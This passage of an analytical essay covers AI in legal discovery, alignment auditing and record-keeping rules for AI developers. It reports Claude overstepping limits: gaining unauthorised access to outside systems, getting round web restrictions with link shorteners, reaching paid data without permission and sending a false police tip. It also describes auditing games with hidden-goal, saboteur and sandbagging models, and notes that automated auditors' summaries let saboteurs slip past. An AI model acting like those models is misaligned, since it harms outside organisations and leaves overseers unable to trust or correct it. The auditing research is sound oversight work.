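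There is less evidence on current models. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on consumer hardware, so confidential files can stay on site. With instructions to reason step by step and examples based on earlier errors, it had higher recall than previous classifiers. But the task was to find government officials' internal deliberations, which US law lets agencies withhold from the public, rather than to decide whether an email's primary purpose was to get legal advice. Percipient, a legal services company, included privilege decisions in a 78-document test of ten model variants, but ComplexDiscovery noted that Percipient published no separate recall or precision figures for those decisions.

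A company that fears releasing a privileged email more than withholding an ordinary one will tend to favor recall over precision. In the DecoverAI test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 26 of the 27 relevant documents but flagged 58 in all. If a privilege tool were equally over-inclusive, more than half the entries in the company's log would be wrong. AI could therefore produce a log almost as unreliable as Amazon's in the Prime case, even if no employee had copied in a lawyer to hide something. An opponent would have as much trouble getting the documents and less chance of proving bad faith.

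AI can also write the descriptions in the log. HaystackID's *Defensible by Design* reports that a panel of specialists considered this low-risk but thought letting AI decide what was privileged was high-risk. HaystackID sells discovery services, and its panel was thinking mainly of the risk to the company withholding the documents. The opponent faces another risk, because a model can write a convincing description for an unjustified claim, without the odd wording that might once have given it away.

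Opponents can use similar tools to test a log of a million privilege claims. Software could look for descriptions that do not fit the date or the recipients, and for entries that match emails another custodian has already handed over. Suppose 50,000 of the claims are unjustified, and the software flags 80% of those along with 5% of the justified ones. It will flag 40,000 unjustified claims and 47,500 justified ones. No judge will read all 87,500 documents, but one might read a random sample of 200. About 91 of those claims would be unjustified, compared with about ten in a sample of 200 from the whole log. A judge who saw that many unjustified claims could order the company to review its log again.

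This is an illustration, and the real error rates could be much worse. The company's software reads the whole email, but the opponent's software reads only the company's one-line description of it.

### Noticing what is missing

A deleted email may survive in the replies that quote it. *Scalable Discovery of Hidden Emails from Large Folders* (Carenini, Ng and Zhou, 2005) describes a program that collects quoted passages from replies and searches for the original of each one. If it finds no original, it treats the passage as part of a missing email. It then compares the replies to work out the order of the passages. If one colleague quoted the first and third paragraphs and another quoted the first and second, the program can recover all three, though it may not be able to determine whether the second came before the third.

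They ran the program on the inboxes of 137 people at Enron. In about half of the inboxes with at least 50 emails, between 15% and 30% of the emails quoted text that was no longer in the inbox. The program rebuilt an average of more than 60 missing emails per inbox, and the average inbox held 327 emails. Fewer than 15% of the missing passages turned up in people's other folders, so most people had not simply filed the originals elsewhere.

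This is a measured result, and the method does not need a language model. But the result does not show that anyone at Enron destroyed evidence, because some people had joined a conversation late and never received the original, and the published collection had already lost an estimated 8% of its emails to privacy requests. The method works much less well for chats, because people seldom quote a full message when they reply and a timer deletes the reply too.

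Software companies sell similar features, though the descriptions here are sales claims rather than test results. Venio Systems' *Do you know which emails are Missing in your eDiscovery Data?* (2019) advertised a program that identifies missing emails and compiles their contents from the rest of the thread. DISCO's *The Power of People* promoted a quick way to show that an opponent had left out its internal emails.

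Language models have been bad at noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best average F1 score was 71%, and no model scored above 40% on changes to computer code. When the researchers instead inserted extra lines, the three models they tested scored at least 86%. They suggested that models miss omissions because their attention mechanism focuses on pieces of text, and a gap contains none. Scores rose sharply when the researchers put a marker in place of each missing line.

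Those models are old, and a current AI agent can do the task by running an ordinary program that compares two files. An overseer has a harder problem because it does not have the original. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) came closer to this problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, where they asked AI to check doctors' notes against transcripts of the consultations. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and measured how often the AI scored the flawed note lower. Random guessing would be right half the time. Across eight ways of asking, the AI was right 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

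Rewording the question did not help much. The AI did better when told to list every fact in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The more sensitive version of this method caught 37% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound ones. Both versions failed when another part of the note repeated the missing fact. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cited, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share the AI's difficulty with omissions.

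A lawyer could adapt the method by listing the records that a company should have. If an AI developer's policy requires a safety report before each release and a meeting every Monday, an AI reviewer could look for each report and each set of minutes. This would find gaps in routine records but not a missing chat between two engineers, because no schedule shows that the chat should exist. Fox and colleagues also made their lists from complete transcripts, which an overseer lacks.

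Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI can spot a change in the volume of messages after a litigation hold, or connect Signal's timer notices with events in a case. If an executive sent 40 chats a day before a hold notice and five a day after it, a spreadsheet would show the drop. Explaining the drop is harder, since the executive may have moved to another app, gone on leave or started phoning people. AI might choose between these explanations by reading calendars and travel records, but nobody seems to have measured how often it would be right.

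### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

AI safety researchers can measure how much a lack of access matters because they hide something themselves, whereas court cases are a poor way to measure it. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular flaw and another team tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed these games as a test of auditing methods in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). In the paper's experiment, human research teams tried to uncover a goal that a model had learned to keep secret.

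Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent, as described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal workings. It found the goal in 13% of its attempts. It often settled on an early theory and didn't reconsider. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that the training data search and the interpretability tools were key to success. It had developed the agent partly on this same challenge, so the success rate may overstate the agent's ability.

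This is the closest experiment to the situation of an overseer who cannot get a company's records. Talking to the model is like questioning a witness who wants to hide something, while its training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are like the company's internal files. An auditor who can only talk to the model has to draw out a revealing answer, but one with the training data may find the text that gave the model its goal. A regulator investigating a dangerous model might also need its training data and weights from the developer.

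A larger experiment complicates the case for access, because the most effective tool did not look inside the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% of the time with the best additional tool, which used a second AI to write many varied openings that the model continued as plain text.

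Tools that examined the models' internal workings did less well. On one group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%, but on others they helped little or not at all, and one tool reduced the overall rate to 22%. The agent sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for evidence or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence, all mistakes that lawyers reviewing a million documents can also make.

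Access still matters. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups, but none included a search of the training data, which Anthropic had found very useful. Their investigating agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools. Even the best tool required making the model continue raw text, which a journalist using a public chatbot usually cannot do. Still, the results suggest that an overseer with limited access should put effort into asking better questions.

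An Anthropic experiment in January 2026 tested what happens when auditors rely on a summary. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, scored them and wrote a report on each model. A human auditor who used these reports and read selected conversations correctly identified all five models within two hours.

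The automated auditor's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the auditor lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries. A regulator who received only the overall reports would have missed two saboteurs, although the evidence was in the developer's files. This is a strong reason to demand the underlying records along with the safety report.

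These saboteurs made no attempt to hide, so the human auditor's perfect score is little evidence that auditors would catch more careful ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested a subtler problem, models that deliberately perform below their ability. It used ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. It also warned that if auditors find a working method only after learning which models were underperforming on purpose, that is weak evidence that they would have succeeded without knowing.

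### Invented findings, floods and planted documents

An overseer's AI can also find problems that don't exist. Freshfields warned that generative AI may overstate or invent factual findings, and may stick to an early conclusion. It cited a January 2026 study in which AI kept recommending criminal charges after researchers added serious weaknesses to the prosecution's case. The recommendations softened only when a severe flaw came with a detailed account from the defence. An AI searching a company's emails for wrongdoing may have the same bias, especially if the company's innocent explanation was in a chat that no longer exists.

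Flooding an opponent with irrelevant documents is an old tactic, and AI makes the volume easier to handle but does not remove the problem. Suppose a tool finds 80 of 100 relevant documents and wrongly flags 2% of the irrelevant ones. If the company hands over 10,000 documents, the tool will flag about 280, including the 80 relevant ones. If the company hands over a million documents containing the same 100 relevant ones, the tool will flag about 20,000, and still only 80 will be relevant. The overseer then needs a more precise tool, or a second round in which AI reads the flagged documents more carefully.

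A company could also plant documents to mislead the AI. A series of memos that repeat an innocent explanation might mislead a tool that relies on patterns it finds early, and employees who know that AI will read their files could write such memos for years before a lawsuit. Hiding instructions to the AI in documents would be cruder and riskier, because an opponent who noticed them would have evidence of intent. None of the document review experiments described here included such an adversary.

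Even a correct inference by an AI may be hard to use in court. Some authorities distrust records that AI has drafted. Freshfields noted that California requires police to disclose AI's help with a report and to keep the first draft, and that the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, rejected AI-assisted police narratives in 2024. A litigant can avoid much of this difficulty by using AI only to find documents, then showing those documents to the judge. This works well for a revealing email but less well for a gap in the record, where the AI's reasoning about what should have been there may be most of the evidence.

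### A company that chooses what to record

Every document-review test starts with a fixed collection, so its recall figure leaves out anything that people never wrote down or had already deleted. Suppose a developer's engineers make 100 revealing remarks about a model, all in messages that the company keeps. A tool with 90% recall finds 90 of them. If the engineers make 60 of the remarks in person, the tool still has 90% recall but finds only 36. The same tool would find 54 more if the engineers could be persuaded to write everything down, compared with four more from perfecting the tool.

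The people who wrote the test documents presumably did not expect a language model to read them. Engineers who expect it may become more careful, and their employer can run the same AI on its own files to learn which habits produce the most damaging evidence. A tool's performance on old emails could therefore overstate how much it will find in new ones. The auditing games have a similar limit, because their designers trained some models to hide a goal but gave no model control over which of its training records the auditors would receive.

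A closer test would have one team run a mock company for several months, with real work to finish and a damaging fact to hide. The team would choose what to write down, which chats to delete and when to copy in a lawyer. A second team would use AI to investigate whatever the company handed over. The experimenters could then measure how much the investigators missed and how often the secrecy made the company forget decisions or repeat work.

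## Records made by AI systems and the rules on keeping them

Engineers at a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable models, have less choice about what to put in writing than the staff of a mock company did, because they do much of their work through software that records it. An engineer can ask a colleague aloud to skip a safety test, but if the engineer gives an AI agent the same instruction, the agent's software normally logs it, along with the steps the agent took and the tools it used.

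### What the work records and what the business needs

| Record | What it can show | Does the developer need to keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code history | Who changed the software, when, and the stated reason | Yes, for years, to trace faults and undo changes |
| Training runs | The data and settings used, and how the model improved | Settings and results, yes; most intermediate copies of the model, no |
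| Evaluation results | Test scores and the transcripts behind them | Scores, yes, to compare models; full transcripts, for a while |
| Agent logs | Instructions, steps and tools | For weeks or months, to fix errors and investigate security problems |
| Internal chats with models | Employees' questions, drafts and doubts | Rarely |

Code history is also hard to alter unnoticed. In Git, the standard tool, the identifier of each saved change depends on its contents and on the identifier of the change before it. If somebody rewrites an old change, its identifier and every later one will be different, and engineers with their own copies will see the mismatch. A chat or an agent log has no such protection unless the developer adds it.

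The records an investigator would most like to read are often ones the developer can most easily do without, such as a manager's chats with a model. A test score shows that a filter failed, but a chat may show that the manager understood the failure and wanted the release to go ahead.

Agent logs now cover most of the coding at Anthropic. The company reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Earlier in the year, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* put Claude's share of production code at more than 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025. The two figures may not count the same things, but by either measure, most changes to Anthropic's software involve an instruction to an AI model.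 An investigator with the logs could start from a disabled safety check, find the agent that disabled it and read what the engineer had asked for. The logs might still not contain the engineer's reason, since an engineer can tell an agent to remove a check without explaining why.

A company may save logs that nobody has read. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an AI supervisor that ran on at least 10% of the code edits and commands Claude produced for more than 90% of the company's employees. The supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week. Other software removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. A fairly small minority of employees had opted out, some because they worked with user data that the monitoring could not yet protect.

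### Who searches the logs

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 are the best public evidence of what can be learned from such logs. In July the company reported three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts.

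That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed the omission in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out the 9.2 million, about 2% of the total, that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

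Anthropic could reconstruct the January incident about seven months later because it still had the transcripts. It found the incident only while preparing to show transcripts to an outsider, which is a good argument for outside access even when a developer searches in good faith. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* noted that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins when it knows about the incident. A developer that searches less will therefore have less to report, and one that deletes its transcripts early may never learn that an incident occurred.

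In October Anthropic published a broader review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It did not publicly name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

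One of the forms was a false tip sent to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that month. The tip went to spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They had the tip all along, but Anthropic had the log identifying Claude as the sender.

When an outside overseer tests a model, it can publish the results without waiting for the developer, so the developer cannot decide alone whether they become public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and reported on 4 August that the model had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October.

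Logging can also fail by accident. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* traced this to a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic. The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could have a later model search them. Without them, it could have said only that it had no record of any misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

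Anthropic disclosed this failure in its August risk report, and had Claude check a section of the draft against internal Slack messages, documents and code. Claude's 24-minute review found the section largely faithful, but more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted in full an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. A regulator with AI would like to do something close to this, by comparing a company's public account with its private files. To its credit, Anthropic published the criticisms, but it chose the files and the redactions, and it chose its own product as the reviewer. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the disclosures "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", an assumption that any outsider without the logs has to make.

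### How a developer could thin the record

The simplest way for an AI developer to limit discovery is to delete logs early. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 90 days, the record of the January incident would have been gone by the end of April, four months before anybody looked for it. A developer could keep the scores its engineers need and delete the transcripts that explain them. The sabotage experiment with automated auditors showed how much evidence a summary of a transcript can leave out. Privacy or storage costs could honestly justify early deletion, and Rule 37(e) would offer no remedy for logs deleted before the developer expected a lawsuit.

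Under zero data retention, an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's outputs after processing them, subject to exceptions that vary by provider. If a law firm uses a model under such an arrangement to summarise medical files, the provider holds nothing that hackers could steal or an opponent could demand, but the firm's own software may still save everything. If the customer also keeps nothing, an investigator cannot recover the conversations from the provider instead. A developer that runs its own models on its own computers can get the same result without a contract by configuring its internal tools not to save conversations.

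Managers can also make important decisions aloud. The log would show that an engineer told an agent on Friday to prepare a release, but not that two executives had discussed a failed test on Thursday. Managers could also use disappearing messages, as xAI's former finance chief says its leaders did. Both practices become harder to sustain as agents take over more of the work, because somebody eventually has to give the agents instructions and enough background to carry them out. An executive who wants a useful answer may have to describe the problem more fully to a model than to a colleague.

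Lawyers could direct the tests so that work-product protection, the separate protection for trial preparation, might cover the results. Two cases about stolen customer data suggest how judges might treat a safety test. After hackers breached the retailer Target in 2013, the company ran one investigation for ordinary business purposes and another to inform its lawyers, and a federal court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the disputed material from the second. But after a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, a judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report, because it already had a contract with the firm for such work and would have commissioned a similar report without a lawsuit.

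A frontier developer would test a model before release whether or not anyone was likely to sue, so under the Capital One reasoning most safety tests should not be protected as work product. Tests that lawyers commissioned after a threat to sue would be better protected. The danger is that a developer keeps its ordinary testing shallow and leaves the difficult questions to the tests its lawyers commission. Meta's researchers described similar involvement by lawyers in studies of teenagers, though judges disagreed about whether Meta lost its privilege as a result.

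### Is a conversation with an AI privileged?

In February 2026, two federal courts reached different results on whether a person's exchanges with an AI system are protected from disclosure. One case, *United States v. Heppner*, was a fraud prosecution in Manhattan. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned that he was under investigation and used Claude to work through his possible defences. He later shared the results with his lawyers, who claimed privilege over the documents when federal agents seized them.

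Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim. Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and a lawyer. Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect users' conversations and disclose them to the authorities. His lawyers had not told him to use Claude, so he was not using it to get legal advice from them. Sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff also denied work-product protection, because Heppner had acted on his own initiative. He suggested that the answer might have been different if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, which could then have functioned much like an expert assisting them.

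In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case in Michigan, the plaintiff had no lawyer and used ChatGPT to prepare the lawsuit. The company asked for the records of that use. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the request, holding that the records were work product. The company argued that the plaintiff had given up the protection by sharing the material with ChatGPT, but Patti regarded such programs as "tools, not persons". Work-product protection ordinarily survives unless a party discloses the material to an opponent or makes it likely that an opponent will get it, and using a chatbot did neither.

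The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because people who represent themselves prepare their own cases, whereas Heppner had lawyers to prepare his. But Rakoff treated typing into Claude as disclosing information to a company, while Patti compared ChatGPT to any other tool for preparing a case.

Neither ruling dealt with an employee who consults a model that the employer runs. Rakoff's point about confidentiality would be weaker there, because no outside company receives the conversation. His first point would still apply, because an engineer who asks an internal model whether a release breaks the law has not asked a lawyer. But if the legal department sets up an agent and tells engineers to send it their safety questions, the company has a better argument that the agent works for the lawyers. The company could then claim privilege over far more messages than any human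 lawyer could read. A judge could respond by applying the primary-purpose test to each message, deciding whether the engineer mainly wanted legal advice or help with the product.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed a broader protection. In June 2025, while OpenAI was objecting to the order to keep ChatGPT users' conversations, he wrote that society needed something like "AI privilege" and that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". The proposal has merit for individuals, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages and arrests, and someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have nobody else to ask. OpenAI would also benefit, because it would not have to pay to store and produce such conversations.

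If the privilege covered every conversation with a model, it would cover an executive's request for help in hiding a test result and an engineer's instructions to a coding agent. Lawyers and doctors, unlike models, have professional duties and can lose their licences. Legislators could protect personal conversations, exclude those that employees have for work, and include an exception like the one for crime and fraud. This would help a frightened patient without hiding much of a developer's work.

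### The Justice Department's guidance of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes, the internal systems companies use to prevent and detect crime. The guidance applies to companies that develop AI and those that use it. The department now calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order issued in September requires.

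Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people told the AI to do, what they decided, what warnings there were and how they acted, as well as what the AI did. As Robinson reported in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (2026), the suggested questions include whether independent staff can rebuild an agent's actions across several systems and outside suppliers, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Blanche also said prosecutors should examine a company's choice of zero data retention, asking whether it was reasonable given the risks of the use and whether the company kept other evidence.

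Robinson's example is an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract overnight, emails the supplier and books the order. If the agent's provider kept no records but the company using the agent saved the instruction, the email and the order, prosecutors could probably reconstruct what happened. If the company saved only the order, it would need to explain why it let an agent make contracts without a record. A hospital handling patients' data might have a convincing reason, but a developer that chose not to keep records soon after a warning about its model would have more trouble explaining that choice.

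The guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular record-keeping procedure, according to the text quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). It matters because prosecutors have discretion over how they treat a company. They may give credit to one whose programme gave proper attention to the risks, even if the programme failed to prevent misconduct, and early detection followed by self-reporting counts strongly in the company's favour. Under the guidance, a weak control does not usually prove criminal intent. A developer with missing logs may therefore lose a chance of leniency without having committed an offence. Developers have to answer the guidance's questions only if they face a criminal investigation.

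The government had already taken a similar step on disappearing messages in January 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division added explicit language about ephemeral messaging and workplace chat to their preservation letters and compulsory demands. The agencies said that companies' existing duties covered these messages, and that they wanted to stop anyone from claiming not to know it. The new language removes the excuse of the Amazon executive who said he had not understood that hold notices covered Signal. But those letters reach a company only once an investigation has begun, whereas the 2026 guidance invites prosecutors to judge retention decisions the company made long before.

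Companies also have a defensive reason to keep logs. *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026), by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, calls audit logs and similar records "the primary defense against FTC exposure", because a company that promises to govern its AI may have to demonstrate that it does. This is a persuasive reason for a developer that expects its logs to support it, but one that expects them to show ignored warnings has an incentive not to keep them, and voluntary guidance is unlikely to change that.

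### Three statutes

The main AI safety laws in Europe, California and New York all require some records. The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models.

| Law | What developers must record | For how long | Who may see it | Maximum penalty | In force in December 2026? |
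|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Design, training and testing; for the riskiest models, also evaluations and serious incidents | Ten years after release, for the copy held by a foreign developer's EU representative | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
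| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs of events, and technical documents | At least six months for logs; ten years for documents | National authorities, on request | The same | The EU has moved to postpone the main rules from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of catastrophic risk, and critical incidents | Five years for anything redacted from published documents | The public, with redactions; the state emergency office receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | Yes, since January 2026 |
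| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same as in California | Largely the same as in California | The public, with redactions; a new state office receives incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No; from January 2027 |

The EU's rules on general-purpose models are the most useful of these to an overseer. The AI Office can demand a model's technical documents and can evaluate the model if those are not enough. But these are documents the developer writes for the regulator, not raw logs. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, although the documents for a released model must describe how the developer trained and tested it.

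Its six-month minimum for keeping event logs would not usually apply to a developer's internal coding agents. Six months also looks short as a benchmark. Anthropic's January incident came to light in August, by which time a company that deleted logs after exactly six months would have lost the logs of the incident.

California's narrower rule on redactions lets a developer remove trade secrets or security details from a published document, but the developer must describe what it removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. If the rule applied to a report like the one from which Anthropic redacted a whole incident, the developer would have to keep the missing passage, and an investigator with the power to demand it could do so during that time. The statute does not require the developer to keep every chat, transcript and draft behind the report.

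The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for five years after a model went out of use. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes, and the amended act follows California's model. The dropped requirement probably came closest of any in these laws to preserving what an AI-equipped overseer would need, because the overseer could have repeated a suspicious test instead of trusting the developer's score.

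State AI laws may not last. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo of 9 January, created a team to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with federal policy, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* described it. The department could therefore end up challenging state laws that make companies keep some of the evidence of what their AI did, even though it now asks whether companies can reconstruct this. Lowenstein Sandler pointed out that federal preemption of general state AI laws would leave the EU's AI Act and federal rules for particular industries in place.

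*Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) warns that government agencies insulate their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their dealings with AI. For example, a journalist investigating why a regulator approved a model might find that neither the developer nor the regulator had kept the relevant conversation.

### What a duty to record achieved at the banks

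None of the three AI statutes requires a developer to keep its employees' ordinary messages. American financial rules, by contrast, require a securities broker to keep communications about its business for at least three years, whether or not it expects a lawsuit. If a firm's bankers arrange deals on WhatsApp and nobody saves the messages, the firm has broken the rule. The regulator does not have to prove that the messages were important or that anyone meant to hide them, although those two questions decide most disputes under Rule 37(e).

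In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $200 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. The bank admitted that employees, including senior managers responsible for enforcing its policy on such messages, had used personal phones for business messages that it did not keep. In September 2022 the two agencies announced penalties of about $1.8 billion against other large financial firms. By early 2025 total penalties had passed $3 billion, from more than 100 firms.

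In response to the fines, firms bought software that archives text messages, banned or restricted unapproved apps, trained staff and hired outside consultants to review their controls, as many of the settlements required. Morgan Stanley made some employees pay penalties, in a few cases more than $1 million. This is good evidence that regulators can make companies spend money on preserving messages, but much weaker evidence about how many conversations moved back to recorded channels, because nobody can count the messages that bankers still send elsewhere or the calls they make instead.

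Even these fines were small for the largest banks. JPMorgan earned about $48 billion in 2021, so its penalty was roughly 0.4% of a year's profit. The number of settlements probably deterred banks more than the amounts did, because a bank that saw dozens of competitors settle could expect regulators to ask about its own phones next. This raised the chance of detection, p in the earlier formula, across the industry.

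That pressure depended on regulators who wanted to continue. In September 2024 two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, criticised the campaign and called for a different approach. The last large group of SEC settlements came in January 2025, just before the change of administration, and the agency's new leadership turned to other priorities. The rule stayed in place, but firms now had less reason to fear a fine for breaking it.

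The European Commission has punished the deletion of messages more directly. In March 2023 its officials inspected International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American company, over a suspected cartel among perfume makers. A senior employee who knew about the inspection deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. In June 2024 the Commission fined IFF €15.9 million, or 0.15% of the company's worldwide turnover, after halving the amount because IFF cooperated. The Commission could impose the fine without first deciding whether the cartel existed.

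That is an advantage over Rule 37(e), under which a penalty usually comes only after a lawsuit has begun, and often only at trial. But IFF was an easy case, because one person deleted particular messages by hand during an inspection and the inspectors noticed. If a timer had erased the same messages the week before, the Commission could not have fined IFF for deleting them during the inspection. The American rule for brokers would have covered both kinds of deletion, because it requires the firm to keep business messages from the start.

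### Privacy, trade secrets and security

A similar rule for AI developers would have to account for the private information in their logs. Employees ask models about their health and their managers as well as their code. Users' conversations are even more sensitive, and a dispute between companies can affect millions of people outside it, as it did when OpenAI was ordered to keep chats its users had deleted. Robinson expected it to be unclear how American prosecutors would treat a company that chose zero data retention to comply with privacy law.

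The rule could avoid some of this conflict by covering the instructions that employees give to agents at work, test transcripts and release decisions, but not customers' conversations. Separating them would not be easy, because an engineer investigating a fault may paste a user's conversation into an internal model, making it part of the engineer's work record. Anthropic let employees opt out of monitoring for this kind of reason.

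Trade secrets are a stronger objection to publishing logs than to keeping them. A competitor could learn from a training log which experiments failed and save months of work. Courts already restrict such material to lawyers and independent experts, or refuse access when the material has little to do with the case, as the Texas judge did with OpenAI's source code. A regulator could inspect logs on the developer's premises. These arrangements protect a developer from its rivals but exclude journalists and most legislators, who would have to rely on other people's interpretations of the logs.

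Some logs are a security risk as soon as they exist. A transcript of a model breaking into a server is close to a set of instructions for repeating the attack, and a conversation that tests a biological weapons filter may contain the information the filter is meant to block. Thieves and foreign governments would want an archive of such logs. Deleting them after a short period can be responsible, particularly if nobody has a plausible use for them.

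A developer could reduce the danger by encrypting old logs, splitting the keys between several people and requiring a court order or two officials' approval to open the logs. It could also give a regulator a daily fingerprint of the archive, a short code calculated from all the files. If somebody later altered or removed a log, the archive would no longer produce the same code, so the regulator could detect the change without reading the logs. Anyone who stole the codes would learn nothing from them. The regulator could not use the codes to detect a missing conversation if the developer's software had never saved it.
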